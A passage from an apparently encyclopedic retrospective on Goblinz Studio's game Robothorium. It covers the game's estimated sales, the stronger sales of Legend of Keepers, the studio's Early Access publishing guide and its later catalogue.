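Later sales do not seem to have made much difference. In 2026 SteamData.AI, which estimates sales from public data, put the game's total on Steam at about 16,600 copies and $162,500 before Steam's share. Such estimates can be far off, and this one leaves out Switch sales. If it is roughly right, Steam sales brought the studio about $114,000 in seven years.

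### After *Robothorium*

When the retrospective appeared, the team was preparing version 1.1 for PC and Switch and was unsure how much more work to put into the game. The update came out soon after with bug fixes and balance changes, though NintyGamer's critic thought much still needed fixing. The studio wanted to move on to new projects, especially *Legend of Keepers*.

In *Legend of Keepers*, the player defends a dungeon for the Dungeons Company by choosing monsters and traps to kill the heroes who break in. The game brought back the fantasy and jokes of *Dungeon Rushers* and reversed the politics of *Robothorium*, since the player now has a salaried job protecting the company's gold.

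The new game, *Legend of Keepers*, sold far better. It entered Early Access on 19 March 2020, and before the end of the month GamingOnLinux's *Legend of Keepers from Goblinz Studio manages to sell over 33K copies* (2020) reported its sales. Carless's *In-depth* (2022), an issue of a newsletter about how people discover games, published data from Verbroucht. The game had sold 27,000 copies on Steam in its first week, nearly twice what *Robothorium* had sold on all platforms by February 2019. By 2022 it had sold 233,000 copies and, with paid expansions, earned just over $3 million before Steam's share.

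The success fits the studio's lesson about appeal. According to Carless, people were already adding *Legend of Keepers* to their Steam wishlists in 2018, when the studio had little more than a shop page to show them. But a free prologue released in October 2019, which streamers played, also helped bring the number of wishlists to 115,000 by launch, and GamingOnLinux's writer noted that the pandemic was keeping many people at home. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from what the team had learned on *Robothorium*.

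Goblinz Studio applied its experience with Early Access to other developers' games. In a guide to developing games in public, it described itself as a publisher specialising in the method and listed *Robothorium* among the four games it had released this way. The guide recommends monthly updates, each with a theme and a name, because players don't know what to make of a version number alone. *Robothorium*'s own updates often had headings such as "patch notes 076".

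Publishing became a large part of the business. Steam 250 lists *Hero's Hour* (2022), *Terraformers* (2023), *Shogun Showdown* (2024) and *Microtopia* (2025) among Goblinz Publishing's games. The company also kept making its own games, most recently *Sandwalkers* in April 2025, according to Gamepressure. *Robothorium* became a minor entry in this catalogue. Goblinz Studio's *Legend of Keepers coming to PC, Stadia and Nintendo Switch* (2021) gives only its title and year in a list of the company's games.

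*Robothorium* was still on sale in June 2026. Steam offered it for Windows, macOS and Linux, alone or in a bundle with the soundtrack and a set of alternative robot designs, and Nintendo listed the Switch version. Deku Deals, a site that tracks Switch prices, now lists Forever Entertainment as that version's publisher. The free prequel is no longer on Steam, though the studio had also released it on itch.io, a shop for independent games. The list price of *Robothorium* is still $14.99, but the game has sold for as little as $1.49 on both Steam and Switch.
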